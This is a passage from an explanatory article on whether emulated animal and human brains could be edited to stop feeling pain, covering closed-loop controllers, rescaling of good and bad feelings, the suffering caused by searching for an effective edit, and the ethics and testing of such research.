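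A closed-loop controller could in principle cover all these gaps, because it would act on the brain's activity whatever its source. In the UCSF trial, patients improved with stimulation that responded to their brain signals, but nobody showed that the decoding was responsible. An emulator would have a large timing advantage over those doctors. *Entangled brains* describes recordings in which activity from a salient stimulus took about 300 milliseconds to spread through a rodent's brain. A program that checked the model every millisecond could intervene about 300 times before the activity had spread, and it could pause the emulation while it computed a response. But if it pushed the brain into a pattern that no human brain had ever been in, nobody would know what that pattern felt like.

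Combining the edits would address more pain. Blocking input could handle pain from burns, and a controller could monitor for any pain that remained. But each added edit would also make the emulation less like the brain of anyone who has ever reported a feeling.

### Turning pain down

Saad and Bradley suggest another possibility, changing the scale on which a digital mind feels good and bad. Suppose an emulated rat values a neutral feeling at 0, a bruise at −2, a burn at −8 and a food pellet at +1. If the negative values were shrunk to a tenth, the bruise would become −0.2 and the burn −0.8. The rat would still prefer a bruise to a burn, but it would now cross a hot surface to reach a pellet, because −0.8 + 1 = 0.2. This is a simple version of Bradley and Saad's worry about functioning. Reducing suffering too far changes what the animal is willing to do, and someone would have to keep it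 from injuring itself.

The other option is to add the same amount to every value. Adding 9 turns the burn into 1, the bruise into 7, neutral into 9 and the pellet into 10. No value is negative any more, and the rat makes the same choices as before because the differences are unchanged. But if only the differences affect what the model does, adding 9 may be like converting Celsius to Kelvin, which changes the numbers but not the temperature. The rat would behave identically whether it had stopped suffering or the programmer had only relabelled its suffering. Nobody knows what makes a brain state neutral, so we couldn't currently tell which had happened.

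### Searching for the switch

Testing whether an edit stops pain means applying it to an emulated brain that would otherwise be in pain. Each time an edit fails, the copy it was tested on feels that pain.

The number of painful tests depends greatly on the order of the search. Suppose that pain ends only when three particular regions out of 20 are silent. An emulator who tried single regions, then pairs, then groups of three would cause pain in all 20 single tests, all 190 pairs, and about 570 of the 1,140 groups of three before finding the right one, or roughly 780 tests in total. Where it works, the faster method of silencing all 20 regions and restoring them one at a time would cause pain in only three tests.

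Milder stimuli would reduce the suffering further, but a switch that stopped the pain of a slightly hot probe might not stop severe pain. Chronic pain would be worse to study, because an emulated person might have to spend months developing it before the first test.

Copies who suffered while researchers looked for a way to switch off pain would gain nothing if the search succeeded. Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one digital person cannot make up for a wrong to another, even if both began as copies of the same mind. A human emulation might volunteer, as people volunteer for painful medical research. Live Science notes that it is an open question whether such research would be moral if researchers then deleted the copy and restored a backup. The deleted copy would still have felt the pain, even though the restored person would not remember it.

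Animals can't volunteer, and the usual protections fit this kind of research badly. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates needs a licence and an assessment of its harms and benefits, and researchers must try to reduce suffering, for example with painkillers. Extending these rules to emulated rats would be one way to follow Sandberg's principle of analogy. But *Painful dilemmas*, on the ethics of animal pain research, observes that painkillers are usually unsuitable in such studies. A researcher testing a virtual painkiller on an emulated rat couldn't give it a different painkiller first, because that would hide the result.

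An emulated rat also could not say whether the search had succeeded. According to Undark, researchers judge pain in real rodents by timing how quickly a mouse pulls its paw away from a hot light, or by letting it choose between a chamber with ordinary food and one with painkiller in the food. An emulator could offer a similar choice by making the edit active in only one chamber, much as Oswell's team did with light. If an injured rat preferred that chamber, the edit was probably giving it some relief. But the rat would also prefer that chamber if its pain fell only from 8 to 6, so the test could not show that the pain was gone.

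A stricter test would compare the edited chamber with one in which the program removed the injury. A rat with no preference between them might be free of pain in both, or it might have stopped caring about most things, so researchers would have to check that it still chose sugar over plain water, or a warm nest over a cold floor. Even a rat that passed every test could have pain that didn't affect its choices.

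Sandberg told Live Science that finding out whether software can suffer may require a human emulation whom "we can ask". If an edit stopped pain in such a person, researchers could try the matching cells in a rat, assuming they do the same job in both species. But scientists will probably emulate animals first, so the first emulations that might need a painkiller would exist before any that could tell researchers whether it worked. Sandberg also noted, in a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, that making virtual animals accurate enough to replace laboratory animals will probably require experiments on laboratory animals.
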